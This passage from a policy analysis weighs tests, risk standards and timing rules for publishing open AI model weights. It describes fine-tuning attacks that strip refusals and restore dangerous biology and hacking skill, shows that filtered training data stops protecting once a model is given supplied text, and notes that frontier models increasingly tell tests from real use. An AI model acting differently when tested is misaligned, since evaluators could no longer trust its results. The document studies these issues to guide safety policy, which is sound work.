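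OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the altered model did not reach "High", and the company published the weights. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have elicited more capability from the model.

OpenAI also altered only its own model, gpt-oss, and compared it with other open models as released. This probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, which makes the answer to OpenAI's second question more reassuring. But the comparison did not show how dangerous the other models, which were already public, would be after the same alterations.

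The results also give some reason for concern. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that gpt-oss was only 1.2 percentage points behind OpenAI's closed model, o3, on a test of practical biological know-how. OpenAI was reassured that o3 was below "High", but it was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. An open model as capable as ChatGPT Agent would have failed OpenAI's first question.

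The hacking results also went out of date quickly. Eight months after the study, Anthropic was restricting Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. A pass for last year's model is little help in judging a new one, so an advancement test has to use fresh results for the model being judged.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer could pass a worst-case test more easily if the model had never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered data. A filter searched for keywords linked to dangerous biology, and in some versions a small classifier then checked the flagged documents. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

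The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant biology text. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of earlier methods, which developers apply after training. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

Filtering failed when the researchers supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer, because the models didn't need to recall it from training. Anyone running an open-weight model can supply such text by connecting the model to a search engine. One of the older methods helped when text was supplied, but no defence in the study withstood this combined with fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right text could also read it without the model. This is somewhat reassuring, but a capable model may interpret the text better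 than its user can.

Ten thousand steps is also a smaller obstacle than it sounds. The attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, and Casper and colleagues think similar ones could cost only tens of dollars. Good training data may be harder to get, since the quiz and the data behind these experiments cost more than $200,000 to create. Nobody yet knows how much the need for such data would slow a determined group.

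OpenAI had a less encouraging result with gpt-oss. It roughly halved some of the biology data, but the model did about as well in biology as a comparable one without that filtering. Casper and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2026 and concluded that removing a whole scientific field seems to work better than removing a narrow topic or an attitude such as toxicity. They left open whether filtering could limit hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills. Thinking Machines adds that a model with strong general reasoning might work out what its developer had removed.

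Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between a model with and without its safeguards widens as models grow. If so, tests of the released version will become less informative as models become more dangerous. Filtering may give a developer useful evidence about biology if testers give the model a search tool, but for now it offers little reassurance about hacking.

### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

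Thinking Machines' account of its Inkling and Inkling-Small models follows an assessment all the way from tests to the decision to publish. The company first ran three sets of tests of its own:

- whether the models knew about weapons and hacking, and could use that knowledge in realistic settings
- whether they would produce harmful content or misuse tools
- whether they could tell harmful requests from harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio

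It found both models in line with other open-weight models.

Four outside organisations then had access before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out help with weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that a model had detected it was being tested. They found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond existing open models and, where relevant, no meaningfully weaker safeguards.

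Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions that complied with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and hacking tests on them. These versions gave no new help and stayed comparable to existing open models. The company concluded that publishing was unlikely to add material risk. It had also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or how easily it can be customised, might make existing dangers easier to exploit.

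This is a good model for what a developer should submit, because it covers ordinary behaviour, outside testing and altered versions. But the worst-case testing, as the company describes it, is weaker than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines trained its models to stop refusing, while Wallace and colleagues also trained theirs to get better at dangerous tasks. The four testers mostly covered different subjects, so only one checked weapons and hacking. The company reports its results without scores, so a regulator would need the underlying data to know what "comparable" meant.

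Thinking Machines says its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier. It wants to widen access at each stage only when the evidence supports it, and does not assume that every model will end up with open weights. It also says it has not settled what evidence should justify each step or how to handle uncertainty.

### The marginal-risk standard

The conclusion about Inkling rests on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to that from existing models and tools. Using this measure avoids blaming a developer for dangers it didn't create.

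*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports this approach for existing risks such as cyberattacks, but recommends measuring the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It also warns that the baseline is often unclear. If companies include the dangerous models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each can justify its own reckless release by pointing to the others.

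Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six of 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred, openly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. They doubt that a company can accurately judge a rival's abilities and safeguards, and observe that no regulator would let an airline cut safety because a competitor had killed more passengers.

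A comparison with a rival model is easier to verify if the rival's weights are open, because a tester can download it and alter it in the same way. But a new model can add risk even if it is only as capable as the rival. Williams and colleagues note that some harms grow with the number of users, and that two models with different strengths can be used together to do more damage than either could alone.

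The baseline also rises with each release, as it did when OpenAI published GPT-2 in steps. Suppose a law allowed each release to be up to 5% more capable at some dangerous task than the best open model. After 15 releases, the best open model could be about twice as capable, even if every developer obeyed the law. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* therefore separates a fixed baseline without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already available.

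A forum post, *marginal risk is bs*, objects that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so each one's share of the total risk can't be very small. A reply correctly disputes the arithmetic. If three developers each independently had an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 99.2%. Without one of them it would still be 96%, so each could truthfully claim to add only about three percentage points. This example corrects the post's arithmetic but strengthens its case against the marginal-risk standard, since nobody would call those three developers safe.

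*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that open-weight releases cannot depend on comparisons with earlier open releases. Most mature safety-critical industries set their criteria in advance and judge them against a stable baseline, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Even Wallace and colleagues, whose study relied heavily on comparisons, advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

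A law could keep the comparison and add two limits. The first would fix the baseline for a year at a time, so 15 releases in one year would share a single 5% allowance. The second would set a ceiling on dangerous ability that no release may cross, whatever is already online. The ceiling would sometimes block a model that added little to the existing danger, and it would need better justification than companies now give for their own limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed 12 developers on whether they had shown that their thresholds keep risk within their stated tolerance. The best scored 50%, and six scored 10% or less.

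### Ecosystem readiness

How much harm a model does also depends on the defences in place against it. Thinking Machines calls this the readiness of the ecosystem, which covers protections such as organisations patching their software early, tools that detect attacks, and research on better defences. A model that is too risky to publish today might become safe enough once those protections improve.

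Tse and colleagues build the same idea into their thresholds. They consider where people will use a model, who might misuse it and what it enables, and ask whether society could absorb the resulting risk. Their examples of resilience include better cybersecurity, public education about misinformation, and checks by companies that make DNA to order. On this view, the same weights could be acceptable one year and unacceptable another. They recommend an overall judgement rather than a separate test for each factor. That is sensible advice for a company, but it gives a court little to review.

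Nobody yet measures defenders' readiness well, partly because it has no natural unit. An average across institutions would hide the weak ones that attackers can choose to target, such as a poorly defended hospital in a country with well-defended banks. Open weights also cross borders, so one country's defences are weak evidence about the harm elsewhere. Defenders learn most by working with the model itself, but each expansion of access also gives more people a chance to misuse it.

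Narrow measures would be more practical. For hacking, a regulator could measure the share of affected systems that had installed fixes for the serious flaws defenders found with the model during the hosted stage. Anthropic's Glasswing partners found flaws faster than people could fix them, so this share might have been low even when the search was going well. For biology, it could measure the share of DNA orders that suppliers check. Each measure covers only the dangers somebody has thought of, and officials would still have to decide how much protection was enough.

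Requiring readiness could also be unfair to developers, who can improve their own models but can't make thousands of companies update their software. If publication depended on those updates, a careful developer could wait indefinitely because of other people's neglect. Readiness makes more sense as a way for a borderline model to advance than as a condition for every model.

### Test errors and the burden of proof

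Even a good test makes mistakes, and their effect depends on how common dangerous models are. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test would catch 40 of the 50 dangerous ones, miss the other 10, and wrongly flag 95 of the 950 safe ones.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
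| Test flags the model | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Model passes | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Regulators could correctly defend the test on the grounds that it cuts the share of published models that are dangerous from 5% to about 1%. But about 70% of the models it holds back are safe, so developers could also correctly complain that it is usually wrong when it stops a release.

If the government had to prove that a model was more likely dangerous than not, a flag from this test would not be enough, because only 30% of flagged models are dangerous. All 50 dangerous models would therefore reach the public. If the developer had to prove safety beyond doubt, passing the test would not be enough, and the rule would effectively ban publishing weights.

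The decision to publish weights should depend on how the harm from releasing a dangerous model compares with the harm from withholding a safe one. Withholding the flagged models stops 40 dangerous releases but also blocks 95 safe ones, so it is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as withholding a safe model. That condition seems easy to meet for serious weapons risks. But publishing the models that pass releases 10 dangerous ones along with 855 safe ones. If a dangerous release does more than about 86 times as much harm as withholding a safe model, even the models that pass should stay closed until there is a better test.

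A second test of the flagged models would help developers. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, it would flag 32 of the 40 dangerous models again but only nine or ten of the 95 safe ones. Most of the models still held back would then be dangerous, but eight more dangerous models would have been cleared for release. Real tests would do worse because they tend to share methods and make the same mistakes.

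Nobody knows the true error rates of capability tests on frontier models. Researchers can estimate these rates by hiding known abilities in models and checking which tests find them, much as Che and colleagues did. Their prompt-only tests missed knowledge that fine-tuning recovered, so a regulator should treat passing prompt-only tests as weak evidence of safety. Tse and colleagues write that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could make a dangerous model look safe.

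These figures support requiring the developer to produce the evidence and the government then to justify any further restriction, a division of the burden that would also suit American courts. Özcan and colleagues warn that without testing before release, people may not discover that a model is dangerous until someone has misused it. If the developer skips a required test or runs it badly, the model should stay at its current release stage.

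The government should only have to show a substantial risk of serious harm, not that harm is likely. A 30% chance that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon should be enough to keep the model on the developer's servers.

### A candidate advancement test

A model could move from hosted access to open weights if it met these conditions:

1. The developer has hosted the same version for the public and reported the misuse attempts and serious failures it saw. It has fixed any failure that would carry over into the weights.
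2. The developer and an outside tester have each altered the model as a well-funded attacker would. They have removed its refusals, trained it for each listed danger and given it search and other tools.
3. No altered version reaches a ceiling of dangerous ability that officials set in advance.
4. No altered version is clearly better at any listed danger than the best open model in that year's baseline, which testers have altered in the same way.
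5. A model that meets the other conditions but fails the fourth may still advance once specified defences are in place.

A test would count as evidence for publishing weights only if it could have detected the danger. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which draws on workshops by the European Commission's AI Office, calls for evaluations that reflect real conditions, detect meaningful changes in performance and follow sound measurement practice. A test on which every model scores 0%, like OpenAI's test on simulated networks without hints, can show that a model is far from dangerous but can't rank models.

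The outcomes roughly match the three zones Tse and colleagues propose. A model that met the first four conditions would be in their green zone, where the developer may publish. One that failed only the fourth would be in the yellow zone, where access stays restricted or staged while defences improve. One that reached the ceiling would be in the red zone, where release stops until a new evaluation.

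OpenAI's study of gpt-oss supplied much of the evidence for the second and third conditions, but it did not give rival models the equal treatment that the fourth requires. Thinking Machines would have needed to train Inkling for dangerous tasks and measure it against a fixed ceiling. Both companies could probably have done this extra work.

The second condition is the weakest part of the test, and the third and fourth depend on it. Two teams must look for the most harm a model could do, but they can report only the most harm they managed to produce with it. O'Brien and colleagues say the results of their own attacks give only a lower bound on the worst case. Attackers will have years to work on the published weights, with better tools and data than the testers had. Officials can allow for this by setting the ceiling below the level of harm they fear, but no study yet shows how large that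 margin should be.

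## Fixed delays compared with advancement on evidence

An advancement test specifies what a developer must show before publishing a model's weights, but not how long everyone should wait. A law could impose a fixed delay, which ends on a set date regardless of what anyone has learned, or evidence-gated advancement, which keeps a model at its current stage until it meets the test. Economic models help with this choice because they measure the benefits and drawbacks of waiting on the same scale.

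### A bank, an attacker and a head start

The economist Joshua Gans presents the most relevant model in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for undiscovered flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, but the attacker has the advantage because it needs only one to break in. If the software had ten flaws and the bank had a 90% chance of fixing each in time, at least one would survive 65% of the time.

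Policymakers can adjust the defensive window and the bank's liability in the model. The defensive window is a period when the bank has the AI model and the attacker does not, so the bank can remove flaws before an attack begins. Liability is the share of the harm from a breach that the bank must pay for. It determines how hard the bank works during the window, since a bank whose customers bear most of the losses has less reason to look for flaws.

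Gans finds that making the bank liable for only part of the harm can be better than making it liable for all of it, even when there is a window. An attacker who expects quick repairs attacks sooner, before the flaws are fixed, which cancels part of the benefit of the extra defence. Under full liability, the bank can therefore spend more on defence than the reduction in harm is worth.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a breach does 100 units of harm, and its probability depends on both sides' effort.

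| | Attacker works at a normal pace | Attacker hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Bank spends 10 | 30% | 40% |
| Bank spends 20 | 15% | 25% |

A bank that pays for half the harm will spend 10, because its expected cost is then 25, compared with 27.5 if it spends 20. The attacker has no reason to hurry, and the total cost to society is 40, made up of the bank's 10 and 30 in expected harm. A bank that pays for all the harm will spend 20, but the attacker then hurries. Stricter liability therefore adds 10 in spending and prevents only 5 in expected harm, so the total cost rises to 45.

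The window changes this result because an attacker who doesn't have the model yet can't respond by hurrying. If the bank could finish the extra repairs within the window, spending 20 would cut the risk to 15% and the total cost to 35, and full liability would then be best. So a longer window calls for "weakly higher" liability, meaning higher or the same. In Gans's main case, where the bank starts with little exposure, a long enough window makes full liability optimal.

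Delay also keeps the model from everyone else. When Gans chooses the window and the liability together, the best policy depends on how much broad access is worth compared with the danger. Roughly, withholding the model is best when broad access is worth little, immediate release is best when it is worth a great deal, and staged access is best in between, provided the bank can remove enough flaws during its head start. Greater value from broad access can justify both a shorter window and weaker liability, so a legislature that shortens the window should not automatically increase defenders' liability to compensate.

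Better AI for both sides makes staged release the best policy in more cases, but it doesn't necessarily lengthen the window, since the bank also searches faster.

### Assumptions that fail for open weights

Gans's window excludes the attacker, but a real one keeps attackers away from only one model. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) estimates that a full attack using Claude Mythos Preview would cost $5,000 to $10,000 in computing, while an attack using a cheaper model such as Grok or DeepSeek can cost as little as $50 to $100. Attackers can therefore use other models during the window, although these figures don't measure how often their attacks succeed.

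The bank in the model also repairs everything it finds. A security specialist quoted in American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model* said that over 99% of the vulnerabilities Mythos had found were still unpatched in April 2026, though he considered this part of the plan, since the partners were just starting. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, warn that defenders will waste a head start unless somebody sorts the findings, turns them into usable fixes and distributes them. Many operators of critical infrastructure lack the expertise or incentives to use AI for defence at all, according to IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*.

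An open-weight release puts far more organisations at risk than one bank. Few of them had early access to Mythos, and many smaller companies can't get enough security help even without new threats, as CSIS's *Who Pays?* notes. Liability may be reasonable for a bank that wasted its head start, but it makes much less sense for a clinic that never had one.

The model also suits hacking risks better than biological ones. A bank can fix flaws in its software until few are left for an attacker to exploit. Nobody can fix the human body's weaknesses in the same way before an AI model that helps people make pathogens goes online, although vaccines and checks on DNA orders would help.

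The most serious mismatch with Gans's model is that nobody can undo the publication of weights. If the waiting period proves too short, the mistake is permanent. This is a reason to wait longer than the model implies when waiting is likely to reveal something.

In a second paper, Gans places liability on the AI provider instead of the target. According to the summary in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026), partial liability can be right for a monopoly provider whose service is worth having, but full liability never is. Requiring every provider to install guardrails would make liability unnecessary. These results are little help with open weights, because users can remove the guardrails and the provider doesn't charge for each use.

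### What happened when defenders got a head start

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, came close to providing a real defensive window. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 large American firms that had early access with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the Chinese firms, the firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and took no longer to fix them. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch.

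Much of the fall in that share may reflect the larger number of disclosures, because the number of exploited flaws did not change in a comparison with large firms outside China. Still, publishing so many more flaws did not lead to more attacks, which is encouraging. Mosk could not see whether customers installed the fixes, and Anthropic had not chosen its partners at random.

Firms without access also got some indirect help. Outside researchers who had worked only on the partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. These researchers earn money by finding flaws first, so they moved to code that Mythos had not searched.

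The data don't show whether faster repair makes attackers hurry, as Gans expects, or discourages them. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) presents another model of attack and defence, in which faster repair reduces the attacker's incentive to invest. One explanation for the difference is that faster repair can close opportunities sooner, which rewards speed, but can also shorten successful attacks, which makes them less valuable. If the discouraging effect is stronger, the case for partial liability is weaker.

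### An estimate of how long a window should last

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) try to calculate the best length for a window, the number of weeks a laboratory gives defenders a new model before attackers get it. Defenders have to find a flaw, build, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it. Attackers only have to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from a patch that defenders have already shipped.

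The estimates for Mythos Preview imply that defenders using it need about ten weeks on average to ship a patch for one flaw. An attacker needs about seven weeks to have an exploit ready with Mythos and about twelve with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The attacker therefore typically finishes first if both sides get Mythos at once, but giving defenders a head start reverses the result. When Landolt and colleagues varied their estimates at random, giving only defenders access at first was the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the model.

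The length of the best window is much less certain. For Mythos it was 12 weeks when the model included one flaw and 24 weeks when it included two. The real Glasswing window lasted nine weeks. The best window also gets shorter as the loss from delay increases, and nobody knows the true loss, so Landolt and colleagues had to choose a value. The estimates of each side's speed came from a panel of five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1.

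These results support having a window, but they are too uncertain for a legislature to write 168 days into a statute. They also give one reason not to leave the choice to developers. A developer compares the benefit to defenders with what it would lose by delaying, so it may choose a shorter window than would be best for society.

### One delay for models with different risks

A simpler calculation, separate from these papers, shows what goes wrong when every model has to wait equally long. Let H be the expected harm from publishing a model's weights today. Suppose waiting reduces that harm at a steady rate k as defenders prepare, so that after t months it is H·e^(−kt). Each month of delay costs b in lost benefits. The total cost is then

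H·e^(−kt) + b·t

At time t, waiting a little longer reduces harm at a rate of kH·e^(−kt) a month and costs b a month. The best moment to publish is when the two are equal:

t = (1/k)·ln(kH/b)

If kH is no more than b, even the start of the delay costs more than it saves, and the best delay is zero.

With H = 100, k = 0.2 and b = 5, the best delay is about 6.9 months. If H is 20 and the other values are the same, the best delay is zero. Delaying this less dangerous model by 6.9 months would raise the total loss from 20 to about 40.

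A third, more dangerous kind of model has H = 500 and a best delay of about 15 months. If the three kinds are equally common and the law must set one delay for all of them, the best delay is about 10.6 months.

| Rule | Cost if H = 20 | Cost if H = 100 | Cost if H = 500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 20 | 100 | 500 | 207 |
| Make every model wait 10.6 months | 55 | 65 | 113 | 78 |
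| Give each model its best delay | 20 | 60 | 100 | 60 |

In this example, a single well-chosen delay achieves most of the possible improvement. Perfect evidence about each model would save another 18 units on average, but slow reviews could easily remove that advantage. An evidence gate that held every model about seven months longer than that model's best delay would do no better than the fixed delay.

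The formula also produces a pattern similar to Gans's result about better search tools. With H = 100 and b = 5, raising k from 0.05 to 0.1 lengthens the best delay from zero to 6.9 months, because defenders can now use the time well. Raising k further, to 1, shortens it to three months, because they finish sooner.

The formula should not be used to decide whether to publish a model at all, because it assumes publication and sets only the date. When waiting barely reduces the harm, k is close to zero and the formula gives a delay of zero, even for a catastrophic model. A law therefore needs a separate ceiling on danger, like the one in the advancement test, for models that should stay closed however long defenders have had to prepare.

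### The advantages of a date

A fixed delay is predictable, so developers can plan launches, customers can plan purchases, and small companies can learn their obligations by reading the statute. It is also easy to administer, since officials only have to check when the hosted stage began and which version the developer later published. They don't need to judge the model, so developers have no score to manipulate and rivals have no decision to lobby against. Courts would also have fewer decisions to review, which makes the procedural safeguards from Freedman v. Maryland easier to satisfy.

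Release dates known in advance can also motivate defenders. In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw commonly gives the company 90 days to fix it before publishing, with a possible 30-day extension. Landolt and colleagues cite a 2008 model by Arora, Telang and Xu in which the best deadline is long enough for the company to write a patch but short enough to make it hurry. If an AI model's weights stay closed until defenders are ready, companies that prepare slowly get more time. Making release depend on evidence of readiness would therefore require some other pressure on defenders, such as the liability in Gans's model.

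Developers could still undermine a fixed delay. They could begin the waiting period by hosting a model at a price so high that hardly anyone uses it, or in a country with few customers. The law would need to require real public access, and even then a fixed delay would not require anyone to study the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats staged deployment as a way to fix problems before wider access, but a fixed delay allows publication even if the earlier stage reveals a serious danger.

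### When the gate stays shut

An evidence gate can respond to what testers find, but the officials who run it have reasons to be too cautious. The public can see the mistake if they approve a model that later helps someone commit an attack, but few people will know which products or discoveries were lost if they hold back a safe one. Officials can also nearly always ask for one more test, since no test proves that a model is harmless.

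The loss from excessive caution grows every month. In the example with H = 20, holding the model for three years would cause a loss of about 180, nine times the loss from publishing it immediately.

Critics of access limits often argue that they weaken cybersecurity. R Street argues that banks, hospitals and utilities stay vulnerable for longer when they have to wait for the best tools. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, warns that attackers will eventually have capable models anyway, so restrictions mainly hold back defenders. These are good objections to withholding a model from everyone, but they are weaker against delaying only the release of its weights, because a hospital could use the hosted version in the meantime.

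Some users, though, need the weights because they can't send their data to a provider. Running a model locally is still risky if an untrustworthy developer trained it, as ekr (2026) points out in a draft on AI security policy. The draft therefore treats open-weight models from trusted developers as critical for security. If the gate delays those models for long, these users may choose a less trustworthy model that is already available.

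### Combining a clock with evidence

One option is to make every covered model wait for a short period, which officials can extend only by giving written reasons. Security researchers already work this way, with a 90-day period and a 30-day extension. Anthropic gives companies 90 days to fix the flaws it reports, plus 45 more if needed, according to FTI Consulting's *Unintended Consequences*. Those extensions have a fixed length, and publication follows.

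Anyone who wants to extend a hold on model weights should name a particular problem, such as an unfinished test or a serious flaw that defenders are still patching, and state what result would end the hold. "We need more time" should not count as a reason, because it would apply equally well next month.

In the example, suppose every model waits two months and officials then correctly extend the delay for the two more dangerous ones. The average cost is about 61, almost as low as with perfect tailoring. But if officials never extend the delay, the average rises to about 149, nearly twice the cost of making every model wait 10.6 months. A short initial delay is therefore a good idea only if a competent agency decides when to extend it.

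Under **release by default**, the developer may publish if officials miss their deadline, as in the fuller amendment to the FRONTIER Act. This pressures Congress to fund the agency properly, but applications may still go unread. If ten developers file in the same month and officials can review only four applications by the deadline, six models go out without a review, and one of them may be dangerous.

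Several details would reduce that risk. The review period could start only once the developer has handed over complete test results, so that an incomplete file doesn't use up the time. The agency could read the results for the most capable models first. A model that reached the ceiling of dangerous ability in its developer's own tests could get a longer period before the default applies, with a quick route to court, because this is where the agency's silence is most likely to be a mistake and the mistake would be permanent.

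If every hold has an expiry date, it ends unless officials make a new finding, so an old decision can't keep a model closed simply because nobody has looked at it again. The more readily officials renew holds, the less protection this gives. Suppose each hold lasts 90 days, and officials renew the hold on a safe model with the same probability every time. The model waits an average of 180 days if that probability is 50%, and 900 days, or about two and a half years, if it is 90%.

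The emergency orders in the July text of the FRONTIER Act have this weakness, since officials can renew them without limit. Requiring new evidence for each renewal would help, as would making renewals progressively harder. For instance, the agency could grant the first renewal itself, while a second would need a judge's approval.

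## Releases from other countries and the limits of a national rule

A national law can delay only releases within its jurisdiction, and most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among them. If American developers have to wait before publishing weights, a foreign developer may publish an equally capable model first. How long a law can delay open access to a capability therefore depends on the open-closed lag, the time between the capability appearing in a closed model and in an open-weight one.

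### How far open models trail closed ones

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months. The lag had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 short tasks, ranging from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those that normally need a specialist with ten years' experience. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, two closed models from February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older.

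In the second kind of test, a model had to carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network by itself. The main attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has only a few of these simulated networks and they had no active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag could be slightly shorter.

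Epoch AI used its index of general ability to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months when near-ties counted as matches, and six when the open model had to score strictly higher. Epoch thinks the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more for the public ones, and closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

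Epoch AI's more recent figures cover particular skills. Its findings page, *Open-weight models*, puts the lag in hacking at six to seven months as of October, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. On a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months in September.

Testers can disagree a lot about the same model. AISI put V4-Pro five months behind on its short tasks, while CAISI put it about eight months behind, according to FutureSearch. The lag can also disappear on a single benchmark. Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, higher than both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But Z.AI had trained the model specifically to find flaws, and it scored below both American models on a test of exploiting them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also trailed the leading American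 models by a wide margin when AISI and CAISI jointly tested it on exploiting 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, The Decoder reported.

A model can also be only a few months behind and still be much less capable. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in June that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a general index, matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. Fable 5, which had just come out, scored 60. CAISI could therefore judge GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models, even though it was only a few months behind on AISI's measure.

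For a legislator, the biggest weakness of these estimates is that they look backwards. *How far behind are open models?*, for example, reports that DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview 4.3 months after that model came out in September 2024. That is the lag for o1-preview, but a legislator drafting a staging law needs to know how long the lag will be for a model released today. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict when open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. Epoch's October figure suggests that open models have been slower to catch up with these two. If Epoch counted back from GLM-5.3's announcement in August, the closed models that GLM-5.3 matched date from January or February, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out.

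The lag could also grow if Chinese open-weight laboratories run short of money. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicted that they would struggle to raise funds as soon as late 2026, and that their models would start to fall behind three to nine months later. DeepSeek, at least, does not seem short of money, since it reportedly raised $15 billion in October.

### What a delay gains when foreign models catch up

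Suppose a law delays an American model's weights by D months, and a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model after L months. The law keeps that level of ability out of public hands for whichever is shorter:

time gained = min(D, L)

If D is longer than L, the remaining D − L months are a period in which only the foreign weights are available.

| Delay (D) | Foreign model arrives after (L) | Months gained | Months with only foreign weights |
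|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 12 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

If a law delays the release of a model's weights by one year, and foreign developers release comparable weights five months into that year, the law keeps weights of that capability unavailable for five months. For the other seven, anyone who needs weights, and not just hosted access, has to use a foreign model.

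Nobody knows L in advance, and using its average makes a delay look better than it is. Suppose L is equally likely to be three or seven months, for an average of five. A five-month delay then gains three months half the time and five months the other half, which averages four months rather than five. Extending the delay to seven months raises the average gain to five, and any further extension gains nothing. On average, each extra month of delay gains one month multiplied by the chance that no equal foreign model has appeared by then.

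The same change applies to the example with a best delay of 6.9 months, in which defenders steadily reduced the harm while the public lost benefits. If an equivalent foreign model comes out after five months, the American weights should come out then too. If they were held back longer, the public would still lose some benefits, but the delay would no longer prevent much harm.

L also differs from the open-closed lag, which is how long open models take to catch up with the best closed ones. The companies that make those closed models don't publish their weights, and American developers that do publish usually release something weaker. When Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights in July, the model ranked third in the world on one general index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). For an American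 model no better than K3, L would have been zero from that day. A staging duty would gain the full four to seven months only if an American developer wanted to publish a model near the closed frontier.

A law could allow for this by ending the wait early when an equal foreign model appears. The advancement test proposed above compares each model with a baseline that stays fixed for a year, so a developer might have to wait many months after a foreign release made the delay useless. Officials could update the baseline immediately for foreign releases, which the law can't prevent, while keeping it fixed for domestic ones. They would need to alter and test both models themselves, since a developer could otherwise pick a benchmark that favors the foreign model, such as the one on which GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5. The ceiling on dangerous ability would still apply, although it would do the least good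 when an equal foreign model is already available.

### Whether China will keep publishing weights

The Chinese government could lengthen L by restricting its own developers, and it moved towards tighter control in 2026. In May, Chinese legal experts discussed a scheme much like staged release. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would be barred from public release or limited to use within China. A journal of China's Supreme People's Court published a summary of the discussion, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). By July, the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones.

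On 16 October China's government published a draft that would ban the export of 14 more technologies and restrict 26 others. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reported that officials described it as routine and not aimed at any country. Of the 40 technologies, 23 are in AI, including large models and agents. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reported that the draft would ban exporting models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on "important data".

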